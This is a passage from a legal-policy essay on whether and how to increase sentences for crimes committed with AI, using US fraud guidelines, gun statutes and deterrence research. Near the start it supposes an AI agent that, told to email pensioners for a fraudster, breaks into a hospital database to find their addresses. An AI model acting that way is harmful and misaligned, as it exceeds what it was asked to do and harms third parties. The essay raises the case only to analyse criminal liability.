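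Most of the AI triggers include little about what the defendant must know. The Department's refers to what "the defendant used" but not to what the defendant knew. The Commission bracketed the requirement of intentional conduct in its proposal to invite comment on whether to include it. The existing fraud guideline has that requirement, but the tax guidelines do not. Under the general part of Italy's criminal code, an aggravating circumstance counts against offenders only if they knew of it or were careless not to know.

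Agents need a separate rule because they can do things their users did not plan. Suppose a fraudster tells an agent to email pensioners, and it breaks into a hospital's database to find their addresses. The fraudster knew that the agent was AI but not that it would attack a hospital. Following *Dean* would make the fraudster responsible for whatever the agent did. A fairer rule would require the fraudster to have been at least reckless about the attack.

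### Proof without logs

A robbery victim can usually say whether the robber had a gun, and US courts have upheld convictions under section 924(c) on eyewitness testimony when police never found the weapon. A fraud victim can say that the caller sounded like their son, but not whether the voice came from software or a mimic.

If the offender used an online service, the provider's records could settle whether they used AI, unless the records are in another country or the provider has deleted them. If the offender ran a model on their own computer, a search of the computer could turn up the model, the voice sample or the finished recordings, unless the offender has wiped it. A trigger that depends on proving AI use therefore works best against careless offenders, who are already the easiest to catch.

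Investigators may use software that tries to detect AI-made audio. Suppose a detector correctly flags 80% of cloned recordings and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If half of the disputed recordings are clones, a flagged recording has a 94% chance of being a clone. If only a tenth are clones, the chance falls to 64%. The strength of the test result as evidence therefore depends on how common clones are in that kind of case, which the court may not know.

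How much this matters depends on the legal form of the penalty. To apply a US guideline increase, a judge needs to find only that AI use was more likely than not, so 64% would be enough without other evidence. If AI use raised a mandatory minimum, a jury would have to find it proved beyond a reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court established that rule in *Alleyne v. United States* (2013), a section 924(c) case about whether a robber's accomplice had brandished a gun.

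Other evidence can fill some of the gaps. One person can't hold 400 phone conversations at once, so call records could prove automation even if the software has disappeared. Good writing is much weaker evidence, because a fluent letter from someone who writes poor English might be the work of a chatbot, a friend or a paid translator.

A trigger that described the deception instead of the tool would be easier for prosecutors to prove. To show that a caller imitated a victim's son, they need the victim's account of the call and the son's testimony that he never made it, but they don't need to know how the caller imitated him.

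### A checklist for drafters

A legislature that still wants a special penalty can test its draft against these requirements:

1. The crime depended on the technology in a way that mattered. "During" is too weak a connection, and "in relation to" is only a little better.
2. The text names the feature that makes the crime worse, such as imitating a real person or contacting victims automatically, and doesn't rely on a definition of AI to separate serious uses from trivial ones.
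3. The defendant knew about that feature or deliberately caused it, and the text has a separate rule for unexpected acts by an agent.
4. Any comparison has a stated baseline, whether that is the same crime without the tool or the typical crime of that kind.
5. Prosecutors could prove the facts in an ordinary case without a provider's logs.
6. The text or its official commentary gives examples on both sides of the line. The drug guideline's hunting rifle only illustrates when the increase does not apply.

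A trigger that meets most of these could apply where the defendant "knowingly imitated a real person's voice or likeness to deceive a victim, or used an automated system to select and contact victims", and the crime depended substantially on doing so. This would cover the cloned voice and the agent but not the spell-checker, the translation or the spam filter. It would also cover a talented mimic, which seems right because the victim is deceived in the same way. In US federal law, the first half would overlap with the identity theft statute, so Congress would need to stop courts from applying both.

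The first sign of a bad "use of AI" trigger is likely to be judges reaching different results on similar facts. Before *Bailey*, one federal appeals court held that a gun in a dresser drawer in an apartment with drugs was not enough for "use", while others accepted a gun under a mattress and a gun inside a pair of boots. Another sign is prosecutors bringing charges that don't match the name of the crime. In *Dubin*, the U.S. Supreme Court listed identity theft cases against a man who made a fake gun permit for a customer in the customer's own name, and against someone who billed massages as physical therapy.

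Correcting the mistake is difficult because people are already in prison. A week after *Bailey*, the Justice Department sent prosecutors across the country a memorandum on the decision (Keeney, in *Department Memorandum -- Keeney Memorandum Re Bailey Decision* (1995)). One defendant had pleaded guilty to "using" a gun in 1990, five years before the justices explained what the word meant. In *Bousley v. United States* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court let him try to reopen the conviction, but only if he could show he was actually innocent under the new reading. Courts also had to return to old cases after *Watson*, including the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Pruett*. By then, judges had been interpreting the same verb for almost 40 years.

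## Setting the size of the increase

After choosing a trigger, a legislature must decide how much longer the sentence should be. The federal fraud guideline is useful for testing different answers because it works by arithmetic, so readers can follow the voice-cloning caller's sentence step by step.

### The caller's sentence

Under the guidelines in force since 1 November 2026, the judge starts at level 7, the base level for fraud offences with a maximum sentence of at least 20 years. The $1.8 million loss adds 14 levels because it is over $750,000 but not over $2 million. The offence had at least 10 victims, which adds two more. The ranges below, for a first offender, come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025), which did not change in 2026. The AI enhancement is hypothetical.

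| Step | Levels | Total | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base level for wire fraud | 7 | 7 | 0–6 |
| Loss of $1.8 million | +14 | 21 | 37–46 |
| Ten or more victims | +2 | 23 | 46–57 |
| AI enhancement | +2 | 25 | 57–71 |
| Sophisticated means | +2 | 27 | 70–87 |

The AI enhancement would add about a quarter to the sentence, or 11 months at the bottom of the range and 14 at the top. If the sophisticated-means enhancement also applied, the sentence would be about 50 percent longer than with neither enhancement. These figures don't account for reductions, such as the two or three levels defendants usually get for pleading guilty.

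The two-level increase is an assumption, but increases of that size are common in the fraud guideline. Its effect depends on the rest of the case. For a first offender starting at level 7, it raises the sentencing range from 0–6 months to 4–10 months. For one starting at level 33, it raises the range from 135–168 months to 168–210 months.

A prosecutor might not need an AI enhancement to reach the higher ranges. The increase for victims is four levels instead of two if at least five suffered substantial financial hardship. With an average loss of $150,000, that may not be hard to show, and it would put the caller at level 25. A conviction for aggravated identity theft would add two years to the ordinary range, making it 70–81 months, which is close to the range with enhancements for both AI and sophisticated means.

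### The 2026 inflation adjustment

A year earlier, the caller would have faced 57–71 months without any AI enhancement. A loss of $1.8 million added 16 levels at that time, because the 16-level band started at $1.5 million. That band now starts at $2 million, so a two-level AI enhancement would exactly cancel the change for this caller.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission raised the loss thresholds in line with consumer prices, which had risen 36% since 2014, and rounded the results. It reasoned that a given dollar loss now reflects somewhat less harm and blame than when it last adjusted the table. The caller's $1.8 million is worth about $1.3 million in 2014 dollars, which would also have added 14 levels under the old table. The adjustment was not a decision to punish fraud less, and an AI enhancement would not simply restore severity that the Commission had removed by mistake.

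The two changes don't cancel out for everyone. A loss of $1.4 million added 14 levels before November 2026 and still does, so a fraudster who took that much would get a longer sentence than before. In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Data Briefing* (2026), staff estimated that the adjustment would have lowered the offence level of 37% of the people sentenced under the fraud guideline in fiscal 2024. Anyone who later measures the effect of an AI enhancement by comparing average sentences would have to allow for these reductions, because they could make an enhancement that worked as intended appear to have had no effect.

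### Two levels and the odds of capture

Whether a two-level increase is large depends on its purpose. If the aim is to make up for AI users being harder to catch, then in the simplest version of Becker's model the sentence must be 1/(1 − *d*) times as long, where *d* is the fraction by which the chance of conviction falls.

A rise of a quarter therefore offsets a fall of only a fifth in the chance of conviction, such as from 10% to 8%. If AI halved the chance, the caller's sentence would have to double to 92–114 months, which would take six or seven levels. If AI cut the chance by nine-tenths, the sentence would have to be about 38 to 47 years, well over the 20-year maximum for a count of wire fraud. Nobody has good figures for how much AI changes the chance of conviction, so a legislature that justifies a two-level increase on this ground is guessing.

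### Counting scale twice

Even a two-level increase may be too much if the aim is to punish fraudsters for using AI to reach more people. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) already makes loss a principal factor in the offence level, treating it as a measure of how serious a fraud is and how much the defendant is to blame.

Suppose that without voice cloning the caller would have taken $600,000 from four people. That loss adds 12 levels, and four victims are too few for the increase based on the number of victims. Leaving hardship aside, the total is level 19, or 30–37 months. With cloning, the caller took another $1.2 million and had eight more victims, which raised the range to 46–57 months. Because the range is already 16 to 20 months higher as a result of the cloning, adding two more levels for scale would be double counting.

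A supporter of the enhancement could reply that, under the loss table, sentences rise much more slowly than losses. A fraudster who takes $210,000 is at level 17 before any other increase, with a range of 24–30 months. One who takes ten times as much is at level 23, with a range of 46–57 months, which is less than twice as long. If AI makes it easy to multiply a fraud by ten, perhaps the sentences for larger frauds are too short. But the same table applies to a fraudster who hires 50 people to make the calls, so the remedy would be to change the table.

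Harm that the loss table doesn't measure is a better reason for an increase. In December 2025 the U.S. Sentencing Commission proposed adding two, three or four levels for fraud that caused substantial non-economic harm, such as emotional trauma or damage to a reputation. This would have covered the mother who no longer trusts her daughter's calls, whether or not the scammer used AI. The Commission did not include the proposal in the amendments it adopted in April. A lack of evidence may be part of the difficulty. When Commission staff reviewed 1,197 fraud cases from fiscal 2023, they found psychological or emotional harm reported in the court documents for only 4%. That seems low for fraud victims, and may mean that courts had little reason to record such harm.

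### Overlap with sophisticated means

The existing increase for sophisticated means could overlap with an AI enhancement too. Courts applied it to 977 people in fiscal 2024, or 20% of those sentenced under the fraud guideline. Of those 977, 74% received it under the general clause on sophisticated conduct, which therefore reached about 15% of fraud defendants. Another 16% received it because a substantial part of the scheme took place outside the United States, and 10% because they had moved the scheme to avoid the authorities. Someone running a scam from a compound abroad could therefore receive the two-level increase because of the location, whatever software the scam used.

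These rates suggest that courts still treat only a minority of frauds as sophisticated. An enhancement for any use of AI would probably soon apply in more than 20% of fraud cases if other fraudsters use chatbots as routinely as the scam workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed.

According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the increase for sophisticated means carries out "in a broader form" an instruction from Congress in the Telemarketing Fraud Prevention Act of 1998. Congress was worried about telemarketing fraud, but the Commission wrote an increase that also covers frauds committed without a telephone. If Congress gave it an instruction about AI and left it enough room, the Commission could similarly write an increase that also covers crimes committed without AI.

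### Six levels for a drone

Congress gave the U.S. Sentencing Commission much less discretion over drones. It told the Commission to add at least six levels if someone knowingly operated a drone during, in relation to or in furtherance of a separate felony, and at least four in any other case involving the use of a drone. The Commission adopted those minimums in August 2026. Its *Amendment to the Sentencing Guidelines (Preliminary)* (2026) takes effect on 15 March 2027 and provides that "use" does not include mere possession. In the six-level cases, Congress also doubled the maximum penalty or raised it by five years, whichever is less.

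An AI enhancement of the same size, six levels, would nearly double the caller's sentencing range, from 46–57 months to 87–108. For someone who used a chatbot to steal $8,000 from one person, it would raise the range from 0–6 months to 12–18, so a defendant who might have got probation would probably go to prison.

The drone guideline includes a rule against double counting. If using the drone is the only conduct behind another increase, the judge applies only the increase that gives the higher offence level. A similar rule for AI would keep the caller's offence level at 25, assuming the cloned voices were the fraud's only sophisticated element. But it would not prevent the overlap with the loss table, because the increase under that table depends on the money taken as well as the use of AI. To prevent that overlap, the AI enhancement would have to exclude cases where AI only increased the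 loss or the number of victims.

### Fixed years for guns

Section 924(c), the federal gun statute, sets the increase in years. The minimum is five years for using, carrying or possessing a gun, seven for brandishing it and ten if it goes off. The judge must add this term to the sentence for the underlying crime. To avoid double counting, the U.S. Sentencing Commission tells judges not to apply the weapon increases in the underlying crime's sentencing guideline.

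Repeat counts produced the worst results. Thomas Deal robbed six banks on six different dates, using a gun each time, and a jury convicted him of all the charges in one trial. The statute then set five years for a first gun conviction and 20 for a "second or subsequent" one. Deal argued that the longer term was for people who offended again after a conviction. In *Deal v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three and upheld 105 years for the gun counts alone, with five years for the first and 20 for each of the others. Congress raised the 20-year term to 25 years in 1998.

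The First Step Act of 2018 largely adopted the reading Deal had argued for. The 25-year minimum now applies only if an earlier conviction under the section was final before the new offence. Congress did not extend the change to people who had already been sentenced. The Act also did not end stacking altogether, since each additional count still adds at least five years to the total sentence.

That matters for AI because frauds committed by phone or online can easily produce many counts. Suppose Congress copied section 924(c) for AI and prosecutors brought one count for each of the caller's 12 victims. The AI terms alone would come to 60 years. Under the rule in *Deal*, with the 25-year term, they would have come to 280. The fraud guideline avoids this problem by combining the counts and using the total loss, so dividing a fraud into 12 charges does not make the sentence longer. The identity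 theft statute offers a compromise. Judges may let its two-year terms run at the same time, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission says they generally should when the guidelines combine counts of the underlying crime, as they do for fraud.

Judges regained some discretion in *Dean v. United States* (2017). The defendant, Levon Dean, was not the bank robber whose gun went off by accident. He faced 30 years for two gun counts. The trial judge thought 30 years and a day would be enough in total, but believed the law did not let him consider the 30 years when sentencing Dean for the robberies. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the judge could consider them.

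With a single five-year AI term, a judge could use the same discretion to reduce the caller's total to about 60 months, just above the ordinary range. The person who stole $8,000 would still get at least five years instead of 0–6 months. Congress can also remove this discretion by statute, as it did for identity theft when it barred judges from shortening the sentence for the underlying crime to compensate.

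### Who gets the fixed terms

The Commission's 2018 report on firearm mandatory minimums covers people sentenced in fiscal 2016, before the First Step Act. Those convicted on one count under section 924(c) received 136 months on average, including time for their other crimes, while those convicted on more than one count received 327 months.

Black defendants were about a fifth of the people sentenced in federal courts that year, but just over half of those convicted of an offence with a firearm mandatory minimum and about 70% of those with multiple counts under section 924(c). These figures do not show how much of the difference comes from prosecutors' decisions rather than earlier stages, such as whom the police investigate. But the share was highest for the harshest form of the penalty, which also depends most on how many counts a prosecutor brings. There is no particular reason to expect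 the same pattern with AI, but a legislature that creates a fixed term should publish data on who receives it.

A fixed term also doesn't guarantee a fixed increase, because prosecutors can bargain with it. In 1991 the Commission told Congress that prosecutors had not brought the gun charge against about 45% of the drug defendants who seemed to qualify for it. In its 2011 report on mandatory minimums, it found that practice varied widely between districts. With 12 five-year AI counts, a prosecutor could offer to drop 11 and take 55 years off the caller's potential sentence. Few defendants would risk a trial, even with a good argument that the voice on the phone wasn't cloned.

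### Four ways to set the number

Most people sentenced for fraud caused smaller losses than the caller did. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Number of Sentenced Individuals in Each §2B1.1 Loss Table Category* covers 4,767 people in fiscal 2025, and about four-fifths of them caused losses of $1.5 million or less. Each method is therefore worth testing on a small case as well as a large one. The table assumes a single AI count and a first offender.

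| Method | $8,000 from one victim (ordinarily 0–6 months) | $1.8 million from 12 victims (ordinarily 46–57 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Five fixed years | 60–66 months | 106–117 months |
| Two added levels | 4–10 months | 57–71 months |
| Maximum raised by a third, as for Peru's computer crimes | No change in the range; the maximum rises from 20 years to 26 years 8 months | The same |
| Judicial discretion | Whatever the judge can justify | Whatever the judge can justify |

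Adding a fixed number of years is the easiest method to understand but the hardest to defend. It makes the small fraudster's sentence at least ten times as long and roughly doubles the caller's, although the caller did far more harm. A fixed increase might suit a tool that is about equally dangerous in every crime, which is plausible for a loaded gun but not for a chatbot.

Adding offence levels keeps the increase roughly proportional to the rest of the sentence. The weakness of this approach is that every use of AI that meets the trigger adds the same number of levels, so the choice of trigger matters a great deal. A minimum offence level, like the one for sophisticated means, would undo the proportionality.

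Raising the maximum by a third preserves the legislature's ranking of offences, but it would not affect either of these defendants unless the judge wanted to impose more than 20 years. Italy's method, which increases the sentence itself by up to a third, would have more effect. It could raise the caller's American range to as much as 61–76 months.

Leaving the increase entirely to judges is the best way to distinguish an offender who used a spell-checker from one who cloned a voice, but it makes sentences less consistent. One judge might add two years for the cloning and another might add nothing. If judges had to state how many months they added for AI, and what harm or risk the rest of the sentence did not account for, appeal courts and the Commission could see where practice differed.

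For a system that already has guidelines, the best choice is an advisory increase of no more than two levels, with no minimum offence level. The judge should apply the greater of this increase and the one for sophisticated means, but should not apply the AI increase if the loss and the number of victims already account for what the AI did.

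## Would a higher penalty deter?

A longer sentence for using AI in a crime could reduce crime through deterrence or incapacitation. Deterrence means some people decide against a crime because the penalty is higher. Incapacitation means people who would have committed more crimes can't, because they are still in prison. A legislature should forecast the two effects separately because they begin at different times.

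The relevant measure is marginal deterrence, the crime prevented by adding punishment to an act that is already punishable. An extra year in prison for fraud would therefore deter only people who accept the existing risk of prison but would not risk the longer sentence.

### Separating the effects

The AI penalties in Italy and Peru date only from 2025, so the evidence here comes from older laws on guns, repeat offenders and computer crime. *Estimating the Deterrent Effect of Incarceration using Sentencing Enhancements* (Abrams, 2012) uses gun laws across the United States to separate deterrence from incapacitation. In Abrams's example, robbery carries five years in prison and a new law adds three for having a gun. A robber convicted just after the law takes effect would have spent the next five years in prison anyway. If gun robberies fall during that time, either the law deterred robbers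 or something else changed, because the law hasn't yet kept anyone in prison for longer.

The same reasoning works for fraud only when the ordinary sentence is long. The voice-cloning caller would ordinarily get 46–57 months, so for about the first three years, any effect of an enhancement on frauds of that size would be deterrence. But an enhancement could send someone who stole $8,000 to prison instead of probation, so an early fall in small frauds could come from deterrence or incapacitation.

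In serious cases, the extra incapacitation from a higher penalty comes late. An extra year for the caller would begin when the ordinary sentence ends, about four years from now. It would also prevent little crime if someone else took over the caller's work, and a scam syndicate can hire another caller or buy more software.

A forecast also has to allow for offenders who switch tools instead of stopping. If the penalty covers cloned voices, a fraudster might go back to text messages. Counting only voice-clone frauds would then make the penalty look successful, even though victims might be losing just as much. A fraudster could also switch from a commercial cloning service to private software, which would make the fraud itself harder to prove.

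### Gun laws in Detroit and five other cities

Michigan's law added a mandatory two years for possessing a gun while committing a felony. Its supporters advertised it widely with the slogan "One with a gun gets you two", and it was probably about as well known as a sentencing law gets. Prosecutors in Detroit refused to bargain over the gun charge. In *Mandatory Sentencing and Firearms Violence*, Loftin, Heumann and McDowall followed gun cases through Detroit's criminal court and examined the law's effect on crime. Supporters had promised fairer sentences, certain punishment and less violent crime, but the law achieved little of this.

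One reason may be that judges can undo an enhancement. The Marshall Project's *Politicians Still Say Longer Prison Sentences Prevent Gun Violence* (2015) cites the criminologist Michael Tonry, who pointed out that judges often shorten the sentence for the robbery if they have to add years for the gun. The defendant then serves about as long as they would have without the enhancement, so there is no extra punishment to deter anyone.

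McDowall, Loftin and Wiersema later combined case studies of Detroit, Jacksonville, Tampa, Miami, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh in *Comparative Study of the Preventive Effects of Mandatory Sentencing Laws* (1992). They concluded that mandatory sentences for gun crimes substantially reduced homicides, but the results for assault and robbery were inconclusive. This pattern is strange if the sentences worked by deterrence. Murder already carried the longest sentences, so an extra term should have mattered least there, and robbers have more time to think about penalties than people in a fight. Perhaps fewer people carried guns, so fewer fights ended in a death, but in that case robberies with guns should have fallen too.

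### Gun laws across the country

Marvell and Moody studied gun-sentencing laws in nearly all the states over 16 to 24 years in *Impact of Enhanced Prison Terms for Felonies Committed with Guns* (1995), using the other states as controls for each one. They found an effect on gun crime in no more than a few states, and little evidence that the laws generally reduced crime. They also found little sign that the laws increased prison populations, which suggests that many of the laws didn't lengthen sentences much in practice.

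Abrams used a different method and found a result more favourable to deterrence. Thirty states had adopted a gun add-on by 1996, at different times, so Abrams could compare the change in gun robberies after each law with the trend in other states. The data covered 1965 to 2002 and came from 521 police agencies serving about 40% of the population. Gun robberies fell by about 5% within three years after an add-on took effect. Other versions of the analysis estimated falls of up to 18%, but Abrams preferred the most conservative estimate. Gun assaults did not change significantly.

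Abrams also checked whether robbers switched to knives or took up burglary. Robberies without guns fell by about 3% and burglaries by about 5%, which Abrams takes as a sign that some career criminals gave up crime altogether. But few burglars should care about a penalty for carrying a gun, so the fall in burglary could also mean that these states were cracking down on crime in general. Abrams acknowledges this possibility and tested for several other explanations. States with longer add-ons did not have clearly larger falls, although the data on the length of add-ons were poor.

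David Roodman reanalysed the data for Open Philanthropy's *The impacts of incarceration on crime* (2017) and found the result fragile. Police agencies report crimes to the FBI voluntarily, and a zero in the records can mean either no robberies or no report. New York's monthly count of gun robberies drops from 251 to zero in June 2002 and stays there, and Abrams's data include those zeros as real counts. Roodman rebuilt the dataset with 3,522 agencies covering 80% of the population and filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Of 24 results from the new data, eight showed a significant rise in gun robberies after an add-on law and only one a significant fall. Longer sentences are unlikely to have encouraged robbers to use guns, so it is more likely that the data are too noisy to detect an effect of this size. If so, they can't support the 5% estimate either.

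### Repeat offenders in California

Another well-known estimate comes from Proposition 8, which California voters passed in 1982. It lengthened sentences for certain serious crimes if the offender had qualifying earlier convictions. Because the law was not about guns, the estimate can show whether longer sentences deter crime, but not whether a penalty for using a tool makes people stop using it.

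Kessler and Levitt (1999) estimated that crimes covered by a sentence enhancement fell by 4% in the first year and 8% after three years. Their 1998 working paper, *Using Sentence Enhancements to Distinguish between Deterrence and Incapacitation*, had put the first-year fall at more than 10%. NBER's *Sentence Enhancements Reduce Crime* reports a 20% fall after seven years, but by then some offenders were in prison who would otherwise have been free.

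Kessler and Levitt had used crime figures only for odd-numbered years. Webster, Doob and Zimring (2006), in *Proposition 8 and Crime Rates in California*, added the even-numbered years and found that crime had begun to fall before the law passed and did not fall faster afterwards. This is a serious problem for Kessler and Levitt's conclusion but doesn't completely refute it, because they compared crimes covered by the law with similar crimes that it didn't cover. An earlier decline matters less if both groups shared it. Their conclusion therefore depends on whether the groups were comparable, which Webster and colleagues also doubted.

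California's later "three strikes" law is a more extreme test, because a third serious conviction could mean 25 years to life in prison. *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2007) found that, among people tried for a second strike, those convicted of it had 17–20% fewer felony arrests afterwards than those convicted of a lesser offence. They faced a prison term roughly four times as long for their next strike, so even on these figures the deterrent effect was small relative to the added punishment. When Roodman reanalysed the data, he found that almost all of the reduction was in drug arrests. Arrests for the FBI's main categories of serious crime were only 0.3% lower.

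Very long prison sentences can also make crimes worse. Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, linked three-strikes laws to 10–12% more homicides in the short run. They suggested that a few criminals, fearing the enhanced penalties, killed victims and witnesses to avoid resistance and identification. An increase of two guideline levels for fraud is unlikely to lead to killings, but it creates a similar incentive to destroy evidence.

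### The Budapest Convention

Computer crime is closer to AI-enabled fraud because the offender and the victim are often in different countries. The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires member countries to criminalize denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. It also requires them to help each other investigate these attacks.

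Hui, Kim and Wang (2017), in *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, studied attacks on computers in 106 countries, using data for 177 days between 2004 and 2008. According to their university's summary (HKUST, 2017), attacks fell by an average of 11.8% in countries that enforced the Convention on Cybercrime, and by up to 68.7% in those that enforced it without reservations. Attacks did not fall in countries that opted out of some of its provisions, such as the duty to preserve stored computer data for investigators in other countries.

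The fall in attacks is better evidence that the risk of being caught deters attackers than that longer sentences do, since the convention made cross-border investigations easier and did not set a longer prison term. Attacks increased in countries that did not enforce the convention, so some attackers had probably switched to victims there. Countries that joined may have improved their own computer security at about the same time, which could account for part of the fall.

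### Attacks for hire

People who can't carry out a denial-of-service attack themselves can rent one for about $20 a month from a website known as a booter. The FBI took down 15 of these sites in December 2018. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and found only a temporary reduction in attacks. One booter was soon back at a new address.

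Police in several countries tried again on a larger scale. In December 2022 they seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating, and in May 2023 they seized 13 more. Britain's National Crime Agency also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that the first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20–40%, while the second had hardly any effect. The overall effect lasted about six weeks at most. Over half the sites from the first wave came back, typically within a day, but with 80–90% fewer visitors. Some operators left the market, and users in online forums seemed to feel less safe.

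Vu and colleagues also describe a cheaper approach, which Collier and colleagues evaluated in 2019. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Its effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

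The advertisements probably worked because many booter users are teenagers who wrongly think renting an attack is legal, and a warning corrects that mistake. People who clone a stranger's voice to steal savings already know they are committing a crime, so they would learn less from a similar campaign. It might work better on teenagers who make sexual deepfakes of classmates.

### A forecast for AI-enabled fraud

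Abrams's estimate implies that making sentences 10% longer reduces crime by about 1%. A two-level AI enhancement would lengthen the caller's sentence by about a quarter, so if fraudsters responded like robbers, frauds of this kind would fall by about 2.5%. If half of the offenders are in countries where nobody will arrest them, the fall would be 1.25%, or about 280 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints the FBI counted for 2025. This forecast is optimistic, because Roodman's reanalysis suggests the effect on robbers was close to zero.

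Fraudsters also have less reason than robbers to respond to a higher penalty, partly because victims can't see AI as they can see a gun. Suppose someone like the caller has a 5% chance of conviction, and prosecutors prove the use of AI in half of the cases they win. A 12-month enhancement then adds 0.3 months, or about nine days, to the expected punishment. Raising the chance of conviction from 5% to 6% would add about 16 days even without the enhancement.

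The low chance of conviction also matters because people can quickly learn that a threat is weak. Roodman's review covers evidence of this from H. Laurence Ross's research on drink-driving laws. In October 1967, amid heavy publicity, Britain made it a crime to drive with more than 0.08% alcohol in the blood. Deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell noticeably, but most of the improvement disappeared within a few years. Ross thought that drivers had at first overestimated their chance of being caught; in 1970 the police gave only one breath test for every two million miles driven. Finland doubled its maximum sentence for drink-driving from two years to four in 1950, with no obvious effect on accidents. An AI penalty could follow the British pattern, with wrongdoing falling slightly while the penalty is in the news and then returning to normal.

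Arresting fraudsters abroad is slow and expensive. *Countering the Cyber Enforcement Gap* (2020) gives the example of Fin7, a criminal group that attacked more than 100 American companies. Police had to work with numerous agencies in several countries to arrest just some of its members, and each agency needed the skills and resources to do its part. A longer sentence under American law doesn't make these arrests easier, and foreign syndicates may never learn that it exists.

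Little research has tested whether offenders at home know the sentencing rules. Abrams cites evidence that potential criminals often have very inaccurate ideas of the penalties they face. Some do take an interest in the law. The hip-hop magazine *Don Diva* has run an article called "What Every Gangster Needs to Know", and one member of a hacker forum studied by Hui and colleagues advised others to "never hack without knowing the laws". Michigan's gun law could be summed up in a slogan, but that would be hard to do for an advisory two-level increase that applies only if a judge finds that the fraud depended substantially on AI.

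In their review of deterrence research, Durlauf and Nagin find substantial evidence that making punishment more certain deters crime, and consider long mandatory sentences hard to justify as a deterrent. This suggests spending more on investigators, exchanging evidence between countries faster and freezing stolen money sooner. However, more certain punishment does not always reduce crime much. A programme in Hawaii that gave people on probation short, immediate jail stays for violations cut the share arrested for new crimes within a year from 47% to 21%. When four mainland counties tried it, the share fell only from 44% to 40%.

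Offenders may also keep using a tool despite a higher penalty because it is too useful to give up. The Sentencing Project (2026), an advocacy group that opposes long sentences, made this argument against a proposed penalty increase for fentanyl dealers who use the dark web, the part of the internet that hides its users' identities. Drug dealers have moved from pagers to mobile phones to encrypted messages, and the group expects them to keep adopting whatever works best. The argument probably applies even more strongly to AI, because it saves fraudsters the wages they would otherwise pay someone to hold each conversation.

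### Condemnation and leverage

A supporter of an AI penalty can accept all of this and still make two arguments. The first is that punishment expresses condemnation, and society should mark AI-enabled fraud as especially wrong even if the penalty deters no one. The Justice Department hoped for a "valuable early signal" partly for this reason, but also for deterrence.

Condemnation is a stronger reason for creating an offence than for lengthening a sentence. Some people don't think it is wrong to make a sexual deepfake and share it as a joke, and a legislature can tell them that it is by making it a crime, but everyone already knows that it is wrong to steal a pensioner's savings. Where people do need to be told, publicity is cheaper than prison. California spent $47,421 per prisoner in 2010, many times the cost of a few months of Google advertisements. A legislature that wants to condemn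 AI-enabled fraud through longer sentences should at least say so, and not promise less crime.

The better argument for the penalty is that prosecutors could use it as leverage. They could offer not to seek the enhancement if a low-level fraudster identifies the organiser or the person who supplied the cloned voices. If that led to more convictions, the penalty would make punishment more certain, which seems to deter more than severity does. But prosecutors can already offer to drop the two-year identity theft charge, and they can ask for a shorter sentence for anyone who cooperates. An extra 11 to 14 months would add little to that, and it wouldn't help them reach an organiser whom local officials protect. To justify the penalty as leverage, prosecutors would need examples of cases that stalled because they had too little to offer.

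### What to record from the first day

A new AI penalty will change the statistics even if it doesn't change behaviour. Police will look for AI more carefully once it affects the sentence, so recorded AI crime may rise. Prosecutors may then drop the AI allegation in plea bargains, so convictions for AI crime may fall. Abrams used crimes reported to the police rather than arrests, partly to avoid this sort of problem. But reports aren't an adequate measure of AI-enabled fraud, because victims often can't recognise it.

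The legislature should therefore start collecting data before the law takes effect, and keep the method the same afterwards:

| What to record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Complaints and victim-survey reports of all fraud, with the amounts lost | Whether fraud fell, or fraudsters only switched tools |
| A random sample of cases each year, which analysts check for AI use in the same way | Whether AI use changed, or only the attention police paid to it |
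| AI allegations at charge, plea and sentencing | How often prosecutors drop the increase |
| The sentence for the fraud itself, separately from the months added for AI | Whether judges shorten one to make up for the other |
| The dates when the bill was introduced, passed and took effect, and how much news coverage it got | When any deterrence should begin |
| Where offenders and victims were | Whether fraud moved to other places |
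| Interviews with convicted fraudsters, including those who didn't use AI | Whether they knew about the penalty and it affected their choice of tool |

People can respond to a law before it takes effect. In Abrams's data, gun robberies began to fall slightly before the add-on laws took effect, and the timing of the fall fitted better when Abrams counted from the day each law passed.

Evaluators also need a comparison group. If Congress raises the penalty everywhere on the same day, they can't tell its effect from that of a new voice model or a change in how banks screen payments. Congress could instead apply the increase to one type of fraud a year or two before the others. If that seems unfair to defendants, the authorities could advertise the penalty in randomly chosen regions, then compare frauds committed by people living there with frauds committed by people living elsewhere. This would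 show whether telling people about the penalty makes any difference, but it wouldn't measure the effect of the penalty itself.

The gun and California studies suggest two precautions. Agencies should record missing figures as missing, not as zero. Evaluators should publish their choice of years, crimes and comparison groups before they see the results, because the disputes over the findings of Abrams and of Kessler and Levitt are largely about those choices.

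They should also work out in advance how small an effect the data could reveal. The FBI's count of AI-related complaints is new, so it has little history to compare against. If the number of complaints normally changes by 20% from one year to the next, nobody could detect a fall of 2.5%. Before it votes, the legislature should decide how large a fall would justify the extra prison time. If the available data couldn't reveal a fall of that size, it should pay for better data or stop using deterrence as a reason for the law.

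## Effects on lawful use of AI

A penalty for using AI in crime may also lead law-abiding people to give up lawful uses of AI for fear of legal trouble, which lawyers call a chilling effect. In theory, a sentence enhancement for using AI should have little chilling effect, because a court can impose it only on someone it has convicted of an ordinary crime.

If a marketer faces a 1% risk of a fraud conviction over an aggressive advertisement, an extra 12 months for writing it with AI adds less than four days to the expected sentence. A penalty too weak to deter fraudsters should not deter honest people either. But honest people may be easier to deter, because they have more to lose from an accusation, even one that never leads to a conviction, and they or their employers are more likely to have read the law.

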